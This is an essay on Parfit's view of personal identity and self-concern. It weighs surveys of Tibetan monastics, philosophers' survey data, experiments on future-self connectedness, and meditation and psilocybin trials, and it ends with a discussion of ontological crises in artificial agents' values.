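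Nichols and colleagues measured fear of death with a 31-item questionnaire, which 1,585 people completed. Each item gives a reason why dying in a year's time might be frightening, such as the effect on one's family or the possibility of punishment afterwards. Four of the items concern self-annihilation, including fear of "the loss and destruction of the self". If Buddhist teaching has its intended effect, monastics should score lowest on these items. They scored 5.74 out of 7, while no other group scored above 3.63. The scholars had said that a good Buddhist would score 2.23.

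The monastics were unusually afraid of one aspect of death, but people who retell this result often leave out that they did not fear death more overall. On the whole questionnaire, they differed significantly only from the Hindus and from the scholars' ideal. They may well have been less worried than other people about some other aspects of death. The paper's abstract makes this easy to miss because it says that the monastics showed greater fear of death than any other group.

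### The medicine

To measure selfishness, the researchers asked 1,181 people to imagine having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. Participants made this choice ten times, as the extra time the stranger would gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

Someone who cared equally about himself and the stranger would keep the medicine when it would give the stranger less than six months and give it away when it would give the stranger more, so he would keep it three or four times out of ten. The Extreme Claim would also lead us to expect this, if the patient had no other reason to put himself first. But 72.1 per cent of the monastics kept the medicine every time, even when it would give them six months and the stranger more than five years. That was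 roughly twice the proportion of Hindus and nearly three times that of American Christians.

The connectedness discount permits a person to care a great deal about the next few months and little about the distant future, but it doesn't excuse the monastics, because they claimed very little connection even to their near future. Their ratings for a week, a year and five years averaged 6.1 out of 100. All of them gave zero for five years, so their average for the other two periods was only about 9. If they had based their self-concern on these ratings, they should have given the medicine away very readily.

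Nichols and colleagues consider more charitable explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than the three comparison groups about what they would do. The researchers cannot rule this out, but see no reason to think that all three groups were less honest. Or the monastics may have thought that a monk would do more good with six extra months than a stranger picked at random. Their choice would then be less selfish than it looks, and the researchers suggest testing this by making the stranger a Buddhist. This explanation would not account for the fear of self-annihilation.

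### How well the survey tests Parfit's claim

The survey is better evidence than testimony because it covers many people and compares them with others. But it is not an experiment, and monastics differ from lay people and Americans in many ways besides their view of the self. Monks who regularly meditate on death, for example, may find it more vivid than people who seldom think about it. The researchers sampled only one Buddhist tradition, in Bhutan and among Tibetan exiles in India, and they say it may not be typical.

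It is also hard to tell how sincerely the monastics rejected the lasting self. They all said that their beliefs, values and goals would be completely different in five years. Taken literally, this means none of them expected to still be a Buddhist. They were probably giving the answer their training had taught them was correct. The coping checklist has a similar problem. Two-thirds of the Hindus ticked the item about there being no unchanging self, though as a group they believed in a core self about as strongly as the Americans did, so some people may tick any respectable reason for not fearing death.

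Walser recounts that Richard Gombrich found something similar among Buddhists of another tradition in Sri Lankan villages. Countless people there knew that Buddhism denies the soul but could not explain the doctrine. Most monks could explain it, but Gombrich was still struck by the gap between what people say they believe and what they really believe.

The Buddhist doctrine that there is no self also differs somewhat from Parfit's view. He thinks that persons exist, and he told Cogito that he did not accept the doctrine. A monk who has learned that there is no self may find the idea of death harder to bear than someone who has learned that survival consists in memory, intention and character. The survey therefore counts more directly against the Buddhist promise that denying the self removes the fear of death than against Parfit's more modest report.

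### Innate and philosophical self-grasping

Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics denied the self in theory but still felt that they had one. They trace this feeling to episodic memory, in which a person seems to relive an event, and to the corresponding ability to imagine living through future events. You may have changed enormously since your first kiss, but when you remember it, it still seems that *you* were there. A monk who denies the self can still remember his childhood in this way.

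Tibetan literature contains some evidence that people who deny a lasting self still remember past events as having happened to them. It has a long tradition of autobiographies by people whom Tibetans regard as spiritually advanced. In the most famous, the yogi Milarepa returns to his family home and finds human bones in a heap of rags. He realizes that they are his mother's, and grief leaves him unable to think or speak. A defender of the doctrine that there is no lasting self can say that "I" is only a convenient way to refer to a series of events. But the researchers point out that Milarepa seems to be remembering a terrible thing that happened to him, rather than reporting a series of events.

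This explains why the monastics were not less afraid than other people. To explain why they were *more* afraid of self-annihilation, the researchers suggest that memory sustains the sense of being one person within a single life but does not support the idea of a self that passes from one life to the next. Buddhist teaching might therefore remove the second idea but not the first. Death would then end the only self the monastics felt they had, whereas Christians and Hindus could expect their souls to survive.

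The monastics reported believing in life after death no less than the other groups did. In *Is death still frightening if you believe the self is an illusion?*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2018) notes that this would not be an afterlife for their current self, so believing in it may not have comforted them much.

But the explanation does not easily account for the nonreligious Americans. They too have ordinary memories, and many of them presumably expect death to be the end. If feeling like one lasting person and expecting that person to end were enough to produce the monastics' fear, these Americans should have been about as frightened, but they scored only 3.33. Something else must have raised the monastics' score or lowered the Americans'. Years of studying the self may have made its loss matter more to the monastics, or people who train themselves to notice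 their attachments may be more willing to admit them on a questionnaire.

The main finding fits a distinction that Buddhist philosophers drew long ago. Philosophical self-grasping is the belief, acquired from religious teaching or argument, that there is a self, and further argument can remove it. Innate self-grasping is the instinctive sense of being a self. Argument alone cannot remove it, and only prolonged meditation might. On this account, the monastics had lost the philosophical kind but not the innate kind. Jarrett describes them as monks in training who meditated daily but lacked the many years of practice that expert meditators have.

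A visual illusion is a helpful comparison. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Panaïoti (2021) reproduces, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you measure them. Panaïoti says that, on the Buddhist view, confusion about selfhood is very deep-seated and powerful feedback loops sustain it. If so, we should not expect reading a book about personal identity to end it. Parfit made much the same point when he said that his doubts persisted at a lower level than his convictions. He knew that monks meditate partly so that the no-self view can reach their emotions.

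The distinction can also make the doctrine too easy to defend. If every frightened monk counts as someone who has not yet removed his innate self-grasping, no survey could show that denying the self fails to cure fear. A defender of the doctrine therefore needs a way to identify innate self-grasping that does not rely on the fear it is supposed to explain. Years of meditation would be one rough measure. The defender would then predict that fear of self-annihilation falls as practice increases, which could turn out to be false.

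The survey compares whole groups, so it does not show that monastics who took the doctrine more seriously were more frightened. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese also tended to deny a core self, yet their fear of self-annihilation did not differ significantly from the Americans' or the Hindus'. So in this study, denying a core self did not regularly go with more fear, nor did it go with the lower fear that both Parfit and the Buddhist texts would lead us to expect.

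### Do philosophers converge?

Monastics learn as part of a religion that there is no self, whereas professional philosophers learn arguments on both sides and are free to reach their own conclusions. If careful reflection leads people to one view about personal identity, we might hope to see signs of this in philosophers' views.

The best evidence comes from surveys that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, carried out in 2009 and 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe the larger 2020 survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The figures below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. They exclude people who skipped a question or did not know enough about it.

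| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal identity? | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | 1,615 |
| Is teletransportation with new matter survival or death? | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1% | 1,575 |
| Is replacing the brain with a digital emulation survival or death? | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 1,016 |
| Would you choose immortality? | Yes 44.9%, no 41.3% | 1,113 |

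Philosophers come closest to agreement in rejecting the further fact, which only about one in seven accepted or leaned towards. Fifty-five per cent chose either the psychological or the biological view alone, and Reductionists typically hold a view of one of these kinds. Many others gave answers that fit none of the three options.

Philosophers agree much less about what follows, and they divide almost evenly on whether a person survives teletransportation. The division is only partly due to those who hold the biological view. In the survey, 705 people favoured the psychological view but only 555 thought that the traveller survives, so at least 150 supporters of the psychological view did not say that he does. Some of them may think that psychological continuity must have its normal cause, and others may have skipped the question.

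Even these answers do not show how many philosophers agree with Parfit about what matters. A philosopher who agrees with him could answer "death" merely as a choice of description and still step into the cubicle happily, and one who answers "survival" might still think that identity is all that matters. It would have been useful to ask whether the traveller has reason to dread the journey, but the survey asked only how to describe it.

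The question about immortality is closer to self-concern, and it also divides philosophers almost evenly. But a philosopher might refuse immortality because she expects to be bored, or because she thinks she would have almost no connection to the person living her life in a thousand years. Only the second reason is related to Reductionism. We also can't tell from the overall percentages whether philosophers who reject the further fact are any less keen to live forever.

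Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their results as a guide to the truth, because they say it is not clear whether philosophy tends to converge to it. Philosophers might agree because they had the same teachers, or because people who find a view absurd tend not to study the subject. Most philosophers also specialize in something other than personal identity, so they are far from ideally informed about it. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that idealized reflection would leave people divided, but it makes it risky to assume that everyone who thought long enough about the self would arrive at Parfit's view of death.

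Further thinking also seems to have changed few minds. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both surveys, and support for most positions changed by less than 2 percentage points in eleven years. No view about personal identity or teletransportation was among the ten whose support changed most. These are net figures, so many philosophers could still have changed their minds about the self, but only if about as many moved towards each view as away from it.

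## Experiments and trials that change how people see themselves over time

Experiments can isolate the effect of how people see themselves better than a survey of monastics can. If researchers randomly assign some people to read that people stay the same and others to read that people change, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they read.

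The experiments described here changed how much people expected their personality, values and goals to alter over the next year. None of them taught anyone Reductionism, and people can expect to change a little or a lot whether they are Reductionists or believe in souls. The experiments therefore show how people treat a later self to whom they feel weakly connected, which is only indirect evidence of what happens when someone stops believing in the further fact.

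### Patience

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, approached 141 students at an American university a week or two before they graduated. About half read that graduation would radically change the characteristics that made them who they were. The others read that these characteristics were fixed by the end of adolescence. Each student then chose eight times between a $120 gift card next week and a card worth between $120 and $240 in a year, knowing that one participant would win a card he or she had chosen. Students who had read that they would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait the year, while the others wanted $51. These averages exclude seven students who did not summarize the passage correctly.

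Uncertainty about future tastes doesn't seem to explain why people who expect to change are impatient. Such uncertainty can be a reason not to wait. A student who may lose her taste for travel has a reason to use a travel voucher soon, however much she cares about her later self. Bartels and Urminsky tested this explanation on 118 young adults. Some had to name the shop for their gift card in advance, and others could choose it when the card arrived. If uncertainty caused the impatience, being able to choose later should have reduced it. Participants preferred the flexible card, but expecting to change made them impatient to about the same degree with either card.

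In another experiment, 97 undergraduates all read that the evidence about the stability of identity was mixed. Bartels and Urminsky then asked some of them how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would stay stable over the next year, and asked the rest about ten. Ten reasons seem harder to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were less stable than they had thought. Those asked about ten reasons treated $100 in a year as worth about $48 now, while those asked about two treated it as worth about $65. The same question had a similar effect on 71 adults recruited online when the delay was a year, but when the delay was a month, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

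Bartels and Urminsky also studied students whose expectations they had not tried to change. They asked the students how connected they felt to the people they would be in a year, and three weeks later offered 57 of them another set of gift cards. Students who felt more connected were more patient, with a correlation of 0.29, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in patience. An earlier study by Shane Frederick had found no such correlation.

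Many people seem to act roughly as the connectedness discount permits, without having read any philosophy. Bartels and Urminsky present this as a description of behaviour, but add that such impatience could be reasonable if people are right about how much they will change. In these experiments, people had little basis for judging this. A student learns nothing about her future from being asked for ten reasons instead of two. The graduating students read opposite summaries of the research, which can't both have been right. A summary could therefore make someone more or less patient whether or not it was true, which should make us cautious about treating a shift in self-concern as a sign of insight.

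### Generosity

An impatient person favors his present self over his later self without necessarily doing more for anyone else, whereas Parfit also reported caring more about other people.

Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013), in *Selfless giving*, tested whether people who feel less connected to their later selves are more generous. They gave adults recruited online a one-in-four chance of winning $6, and asked how much of it they would give to the charity Save the Children. Some would receive any winnings in a week, and others in a year. In the first study, of 125 people, those who felt less connected to the person they would be in a year gave more of the money due in a year. Connectedness made no difference to how much people gave when the money was due in a week.

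The researchers then repeated the study with 155 people, after leading half to expect to change and half to expect to stay the same. Those who expected to change gave more than the others when the money was due in a year, but not when it was due in a week. A third study found the same pattern in 140 Columbia University students. The effect remained after controlling for the students' altruism and empathy, which the researchers had measured at least two weeks earlier.

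Expecting to change made people give more only when the money would otherwise have gone to a later self they felt distant from. If it had made them care more about poor children, they should have given more in both cases. The third study also found that students who were less willing to wait for money of their own gave more of the money due in a year. Bartels and colleagues conclude that people gave more because they put less weight on their own later interests, and so relatively more on other people's.

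This can happen without any new sympathy for others. Suppose a woman values a dollar for a child abroad at 60 per cent of a dollar for herself, so she keeps her bonus. She then reads that she will be very different in a year, and comes to value a dollar for her later self at only 50 per cent of a dollar for herself now. She gives next year's bonus away, although she cares about the child as much as before. If she had valued the child's dollar at 30 per cent, she would have kept the money, and reading the passage would have made her less prudent without benefiting anybody.

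This effect is much more limited than the one Parfit described. It moves resources from a person's later self to others only if the person already cares about those others and must choose directly between them and his later self. Outside such choices, weak connectedness may even go with worse behaviour. Bartels and colleagues mention research by Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson, who found that people who felt more connected to their future selves behaved less unethically towards others. This may be because a person who doesn't care about his later self has less to fear from being caught.

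In a fourth study, Bartels and colleagues asked people to list ten others, from their closest friend to an acquaintance, leaving out partners and children. Participants rated how connected they felt to these people now and to themselves at various times up to fifty years ahead. In a pilot study, people rated their connection to their closest friend on average 15 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than their connection to themselves in twenty years. When 68 people later divided an imaginary $155 between someone on their list now and themselves in the future, they tended to give more when they felt more connected to the other person than to their future self.

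Distance in time may explain part of that tendency, because the later selves to whom people felt least connected were also the furthest away. People might give $155 to a friend now because they may not live another fifty years, or because the money will buy less by then. The ratings also don't quite measure what Parfit meant by connectedness. Participants rated how far two people share traits, values and goals, and a friend can share all of these with me. But she can't remember my experiences from the inside or carry out an intention because I formed it. The study suggests that people are generous to those who resemble them, but it doesn't show that they care about Relation R.

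### Punishment and pain

Weak connectedness might also loosen a person's ties to her past. In experiments that Tierney, Howard and colleagues report in *How Many of Us are There?*, 182 people read either that the self changes a lot or that it stays much the same. They then imagined that someone had just discovered they had cheated in an exam a week or a year ago, and rated how much punishment they deserved, from none to the maximum their school allowed. Those who had read that people change thought they deserved less punishment for cheating a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. People who want to avoid punishment may, however, be more willing to accept a theory that makes someone else responsible.

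The most important result for self-concern comes from another experiment by Tierney and colleagues, who asked 132 people to imagine having root canal treatment in a week or in a year, and to say how anxious they would feel about it now. People were much more anxious about treatment in a week than in a year, but it made almost no difference whether they had read that they would change or stay the same.

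For each experiment, the table gives the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. A gap of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The figures are approximate conversions from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Number of people compared | Effect of expecting to change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartels and Urminsky, graduating students | 134 | Less patient for a gift card | 0.4 |
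| Bartels and Urminsky, choice of shop | 118 | Less patient for a gift card | 0.4 |
| Bartels and Urminsky, ten reasons or two | 97 | Less patient for money | 0.7 |
| Bartels and Urminsky, online adults | 71 | Less patient for money over a year | 0.5 |
| Bartels and colleagues, online adults | 79 | Gave more of next year's money | 0.8 |
| Bartels and colleagues, Columbia students | 71 | Gave more of next year's money | 0.6 |
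| Tierney and colleagues, root canal | 132 | No clear change in anxiety | under 0.1 |

The root canal experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, especially for treatment a year away, where each group had only about thirty people. But Tierney and colleagues predicted the result, and it is consistent with surveys by Nichols and Bruno, in which more than 80 per cent of people denied that a future person with none of their memories could be them. When people instead imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality, followed by painful injections, they overwhelmingly agreed that they would feel the pain. Williams had the same reaction to his torture case.

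Tierney and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways people represent themselves. People know what they are like as a matter of fact, and patients with profound amnesia who can't recall a single event from their lives can still describe their personalities accurately. People also remember and imagine events from the inside, as even the monastics seem to do, and this does not depend on their traits staying the same. On this account, a passage about changing traits affects the first kind of self-representation and so influences decisions about money, but dread of pain depends on the second.

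This supports Parfit's critics, especially Velleman, who thinks that first-personal concern for a later self does not depend on resembling that self. It also counts against the connectedness discount as an account of how people feel. If people cared less about everything that happens to a weakly connected self, they should have dreaded the root canal less. But a Reductionist can point out that the passages did not change any belief in a further fact. Someone who thinks that the patient in the dentist's chair will be wholly and definitely her has no reason to dread the procedure less just because the patient will have new tastes. The experiment cannot show whether her dread would weaken if she gave up this belief.

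### Replications and longer trials

Many of these experiments were small, and their results could be flukes or depend on details of the method. Later evidence about connectedness and patience is mixed.

The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* covers eleven experiments that tried to make people feel more connected to the future or to their future selves, and ten of them made people more patient. But the review groups very different interventions together. In one experiment, people who wanted to lose weight saw a slimmer version of themselves in virtual reality. In another, people read words such as "self-control". Such interventions may work for reasons unrelated to beliefs about personal identity. The success rate may also be inflated, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work.

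Attempts to repeat particular results have gone less well. *Letters to our Future Selves?* reports two large, preregistered replications of studies in which people wrote a letter to their future selves. The results cast doubt on the claim that such letters reduce delinquent decisions and risky investments. A University of Bonn dissertation, *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, likewise found evidence against the idea that short writing tasks reliably make people more future-oriented. One of its tasks made people's distant future selves more vivid to them, by about 0.4 standard deviations, but did not affect their general thinking about the future or their self-control.

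A later paper by Bartels and Urminsky (2015) argued that people spend less when they both feel connected to their future selves and notice what else their money could buy. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt by Chandler and Kline Struhl in 2026 to replicate this finding. Reminding people of other uses for their money did make them less willing to buy, but how connected they felt to their future selves made no difference. This is a reason to trust the 2011 experiments somewhat less, though it does not directly refute them because they had a different design.

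The largest recent trial aimed to strengthen connectedness and followed people for longer. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (2026), van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues randomly assigned 321 first-year students in the Netherlands to one of three groups. For three weeks, one group interacted with a digital version of their future selves on a phone, and another did so in virtual reality. The third group only set goals. The first two groups each came to feel 0.43 standard deviations more connected to their future selves than the third. Six months later, much of this gain had disappeared.

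The students did not become noticeably less impulsive, and they were no less likely to engage in self-defeating behaviour. Those who used virtual reality met more of their weekly goals, but their academic results did not improve. The increase in connectedness was close to the difference Bartels and Urminsky produced with a short passage in one of their pretests, so it seems people can feel considerably more connected to their future selves without behaving much more prudently. A questionnaire about impulsiveness might still miss a small change in how someone chooses between gift cards. The students also knew which treatment they were getting, which could have raised their ratings of connectedness even if little else changed.

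Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) cite studies linking a sense of continuity with one's future self to exercise, academic diligence and prudent financial decisions. These links don't show which comes first. A woman with a secure job and a settled home has good reason to expect to be much the same next year, and she also finds it easier to save.

These experiments on patience, giving and punishment concern prudence, and they did not measure how people felt about dying. The closest evidence is a pretest in which Bartels and Urminsky had 73 people complete word fragments to see whether reading about an unstable identity had brought death to mind, and it had not. This rules out the explanation that people were impatient for money because the passage had reminded them that life is short. But people can think about death without fearing it, so the pretest doesn't show whether anyone minded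 death less.

Other researchers tested the opposite direction of influence, whether thinking about death changes how patient people are. Earlier work had suggested that reminding people of their mortality changes how they weigh present and future rewards. *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports a close replication with a sufficiently large sample that did not find this effect. So there is little reason to treat impatience as a proxy for a person's attitude to death.

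### Long-term meditators

Reading a passage takes two minutes, whereas some Buddhists meditate for decades. Nichols and colleagues point out that none of the monastics who feared self-annihilation so much was a long-term meditator.

Nichols and colleagues found no reliable relation between age and fear of self-annihilation among the monastics, but among the Hindus and the Americans, older people were less afraid. Older monastics have usually practised for longer, so if practice gradually removed the fear, they should have been less afraid than younger ones. This counts a little against the view that ordinary monastic life reduces the fear. It is not much evidence against an effect of prolonged meditation, since age is a poor measure of practice.

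Researchers have also recorded experienced meditators' brain activity while showing them reminders of death. In one study, meditators showed less of the defensive response that other people had shown when death-related words appeared with their own faces. This is suggestive, but a brief brain response differs from what someone feels when given a bad diagnosis, and even more from how much they would give up for a stranger.

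Self-selection is harder to solve, because researchers can't randomly assign people to twenty years of meditation. Those who keep it up may have been calmer about death to begin with, while people who found the loss of self frightening may have stopped. Long-term meditators have usually also absorbed a body of teaching and made friends who share it, and they know how an advanced practitioner is supposed to feel about dying. So even if they were much calmer about death than other people, it would be unclear whether this came from altered experience, belief, or the sort of people they already were.

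### Psilocybin and the fear of death

Drugs avoid part of this problem, because researchers can randomly choose who takes them and when. Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can make people feel for several hours that the boundary between themselves and the world has weakened or disappeared. In 2016, teams at Johns Hopkins University and New York University published the two best-known trials of the drug in patients with anxiety or depression caused by cancer. Each patient took a substantial dose in one session and a comparison treatment in another, in random order. The comparison was a very small dose of psilocybin at Johns Hopkins and niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, at New York University.

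In both trials, patients became much less anxious and depressed after the substantial dose. They also reported feeling more at ease about death, and most still felt better six months later. Because these patients had good reason to think about dying, the results bear more directly on Parfit's claim than experiments with gift cards do.

The trials do not show that weaker self-concern caused the improvement. A patient who hallucinates can usually tell that she hasn't taken a vitamin, so the comparison is much less blind than the trial design suggests. She may feel better because she expected to, and a patient who realises she received the comparison treatment may feel worse from disappointment. People who volunteer to take a psychedelic probably hope for more from it than most patients would, and many of the volunteers had taken one before. They also received a great deal of skilled attention.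 By the six-month follow-up, everyone had taken the substantial dose, so no untreated group remained for comparison.

Both teams found that patients who had more intense mystical experiences tended to improve more. But the questionnaires count joy, a sense of sacredness and a conviction of having met ultimate reality as parts of a mystical experience, along with a sense of unity. A patient might lose her fear because her sense of self dissolved, or because she felt overwhelmingly loved. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, or even that the experience caused the improvement, because some people may respond more strongly to the drug in every way.

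Psychedelics may also change what people believe, possibly in ways that conflict with Reductionism. At least one large survey of people before and after they used psychedelics found that, on average, they moved away from the view that everything is physical. If a dying patient becomes convinced that her consciousness belongs to something that will outlast her body, her new view is much closer to belief in a further fact than to Parfit's view, and her calm is like that of someone who comes to believe in heaven.

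A belief that arrives this way can still be true and justified. A chemist can see the structure of a molecule in a dream and then check it in the laboratory. If a patient leaves a session thinking she has no deep self, then works through the arguments and finds them sound, her belief rests on the arguments. But if she stays convinced only because the experience felt so real, it would be odd to count the change as a result of reflection. She hasn't learned a new fact or noticed a mistake in her reasoning, and a different drug might have made her equally sure of the opposite.

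### Belief, felt connection and altered experience

Self-concern might weaken because a person comes to believe that she has no lasting self, because she feels less connected to the person she will be, or because her sense of being a self changes, for a few hours or permanently. Parfit describes the first two together, reporting both a conclusion he had reached and the feeling that the walls of a glass tunnel had disappeared.

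Of the three, belief seems to have the weakest effect on dread. The monastics denied a lasting self, yet feared losing it more than any other group did. Among the people who imagined a root canal, what they had read about the self made no detectable difference to their anxiety, though they had read only a short passage. These results fit Sotala's suggestion that abstract reasoning has little control over the system that produces dread. They also fit Parfit's own experience, since he remained distressed by the thought of future pain.

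The evidence conflicts on generosity. In the experiments by Bartels and colleagues, people who expected to change were more willing to give to a charity. Of all the groups, the monastics said they would change the most, but they were the least willing to give their medicine to a stranger. The size of the stakes may explain some of this, because giving up part of a possible $6 is much easier than giving up six months of life.

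Another explanation is that the two sets of ratings measured different things. A student who has just read that graduation will transform her may picture someone unfamiliar receiving the gift card. A monk who gives the doctrinally correct answer of zero may still picture himself in five years as vividly as anyone else. If so, felt connection influences how people divide money between themselves and others, while a professed belief does not necessarily do so. But felt connection is hard to study separately, since researchers usually measure it by asking people how similar they think they will be in the future.

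Altered experience is the most promising way to change how people feel about death, if only because the cancer patients did feel differently about it. It is also the hardest to interpret, because psilocybin changes mood, belief and the sense of self within hours, and meditators change all three together over years.

An experiment on Parfit's claim would need to change belief in the further fact and as little else as possible. Researchers could randomly assign students to a course on Parfit's arguments, the best defences of the soul, or an unrelated area of philosophy. Several months later, they could check which students had changed their minds about personal identity and ask all of them about a painful operation, their own death, and a gift to charity that they would have to make that day. Parfit's report suggests that students who studied his arguments would mind death less and give more,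 but still dread the operation. Adams and Wolf would expect students who understood the arguments to show no change in any of these attitudes. If students minded death less but gave no more, they would have gained some of Parfit's consolation without becoming more concerned about others.

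## Restating self-concern in a corrected picture of the world

Suppose researchers ran this experiment, and the students who accepted Parfit's arguments became less troubled by the prospect of dying. Each student would have gained a more accurate picture of what she is and lost some of her concern for her own future. But the arguments for Reductionism do not settle what her old concern applies to now, so she still has to decide that. People who design artificial agents have studied a more general form of this problem, in which an agent's goal refers to something that its improved model of the world no longer contains.

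### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology here means the set of things and states in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc explains that if an agent's goal refers to its ontology, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning when the agent adopts a better ontology. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, suppose a machine models the world using only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all, in which case it has no way to tell which states of the world are better than others.

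De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. For each state in the new model, a computer searches for the old state that behaves most like it, and the new state is given the old one's value. If U is the old measure of value and φ is the translation, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When no single old state is a good match, the translation assigns probabilities to several old states, and the new state's value is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

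To find φ, the computer searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as well as possible. Ideally, one could translate a state into the other model, use that model to predict what an action would do, translate the prediction back, and get the right answer. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the computer matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

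The method works only for simple models with a limited number of states and is too slow for large ones. De Blanc called it ad hoc and hoped others would find something better. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### The object labelled "self"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, applied the idea to people. He imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets, and its goal refers to these things. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot looks for coins in a list of particles, finds nothing its goal can apply to, and crashes.

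Dai thinks our everyday models are like the robot's first one. They treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, although physics does not. This makes selfishness very easy, because a person only has to treat the object labelled "self" differently from the others. To be selfish, a machine whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles were itself. One reader of Kaj_Sotala's essay similarly argued that if engineers add a planner to a machine that learns from rewards, the planner has to label one object "self" to specify whose rewards it is planning for.

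People still function after they learn physics. Dai's plausible explanation is that we keep our old model of the world and consult the new one when it is useful. A hungry physicist eats an apple without working out which movements of particles amount to hunger. Keeping both models is sensible, but it postpones the question of what "self" refers to, and Dai doubts that it would still work in a future where people had many copies or merged into group minds.

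Dai also doubts that a satisfactory translation has to exist. Evolution built our everyday models piecemeal and did not select them for how well they fit physics. Many people would reject a translation that seemed arbitrary, and perhaps every translation is arbitrary. In that case, he suggests, nihilism might be a reasonable response, and we could not do much better than the robot. For self-concern, though, the problem seems to be too many candidate translations rather than none.

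On Dai's view, losing a belief in God is not a severe ontological crisis, because the believer's new model is the old one with one thing removed. Losing a belief in the further fact could be like this. A woman who thinks that she has a soul as well as a brain and a character can remove the soul from her model. But if "me" meant whatever she is, she has learned what that consists of and has nothing to remove. What she should do next depends heavily on which of these describes her.

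### Rescuing a value

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes attaching a value to whatever its object turns out to consist of. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair because they think this means that there is no heat and that their sensation of it was an illusion. Others conclude that there is as much heat as ever, and that they now know what it is.

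Yudkowsky argues that the despair needs an extra premise. Heat does consist of moving particles, but physics does not support the value judgment that only a basic, indivisible heat would be worth having. His rule is that when one thing turns out to consist of another, we should by default feel about the second as we felt about the first. Johnston's defence of ordinary self-concern is similar, though Yudkowsky's rule is only a default that other considerations can override.

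Yudkowsky also explains why the despair is tempting. Our emotions respond to the picture of the world we were born with, so imagining tiny balls in motion makes nobody feel warmer. Parfit found that his death seemed to disappear when he redescribed it as the absence of certain relations between experiences. Yudkowsky would expect this, since an accurate description in unfamiliar terms will usually fail to move us, whatever it describes. This casts some doubt on Parfit's redescription. Yudkowsky recommends imagining warmth whenever we imagine the particles. A Reductionist who followed this advice would think of "suffering related in certain ways to these experiences" and remind herself that this is what it is for her to be in pain.

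Yudkowsky describes three agents to illustrate this kind of choice. The first values warmth, has just learned about the particles, and is confused and wants to settle what to feel. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third feels about moving particles the way the first felt about warmth.

The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Yudkowsky admits that the confused agent therefore cannot use a desire for coherence to choose which of them to become. He can only appeal to its existing intuitions, particularly the thought that ending up valuing nothing would not be very sensible. Parfit reached a similar impasse when he found both the Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim defensible.

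The appeal to intuition is less persuasive for self-concern than for human values as a whole. If people dropped every value whose object turned out to have parts, they might have none left. But a woman who loses only her special concern for her own future may still care about her friends, her work and the suffering of strangers. Parfit thought that caring less about his own future had made him care more about other people.

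### Rewinding a theory

Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose the species had come to think that caloric was what made warmth good, and then found out that there was no caloric. Yudkowsky thinks they should go back to the feelings they had before the mistake and attach those to the moving particles, which he calls rewinding. It would be silly to value the nearest thing to caloric instead, perhaps electricity. Similarly, a believer who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and then lost her faith, could go back to her original sense of right and wrong instead of looking for the most godlike thing to obey.

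Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that right action is doing what she commands. If they discover that she is not omniscient, they have no earlier state to return to, because the feeling is inborn. They could decide that a queen who knows a great deal is good enough, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

A theory does not always need rewinding when its subject turns out to have parts. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice believes in private property and is disturbed to realize that property consists of atoms, some of which her body constantly exchanges with the air. She can keep her theory because it never depended on a mistake about atoms. The hardest cases are good theories with false beliefs in their history. Christian teaching that God created all souls equal helped to inspire opposition to slavery, and someone who rewound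 everything after that teaching might lose the belief in equal rights too. Yudkowsky leaves open where to draw the line.

### From the further fact to Relation R

To apply this to self-concern, we need to separate the feeling from people's theories about it. The feeling includes the dread of one's own pain and the wish to go on living, and it very probably came before the theories. Animals avoid injury, and children fear the dentist before they have any beliefs about souls. The Tibetan monastics seem to still have the feeling, although they have given up the theory.

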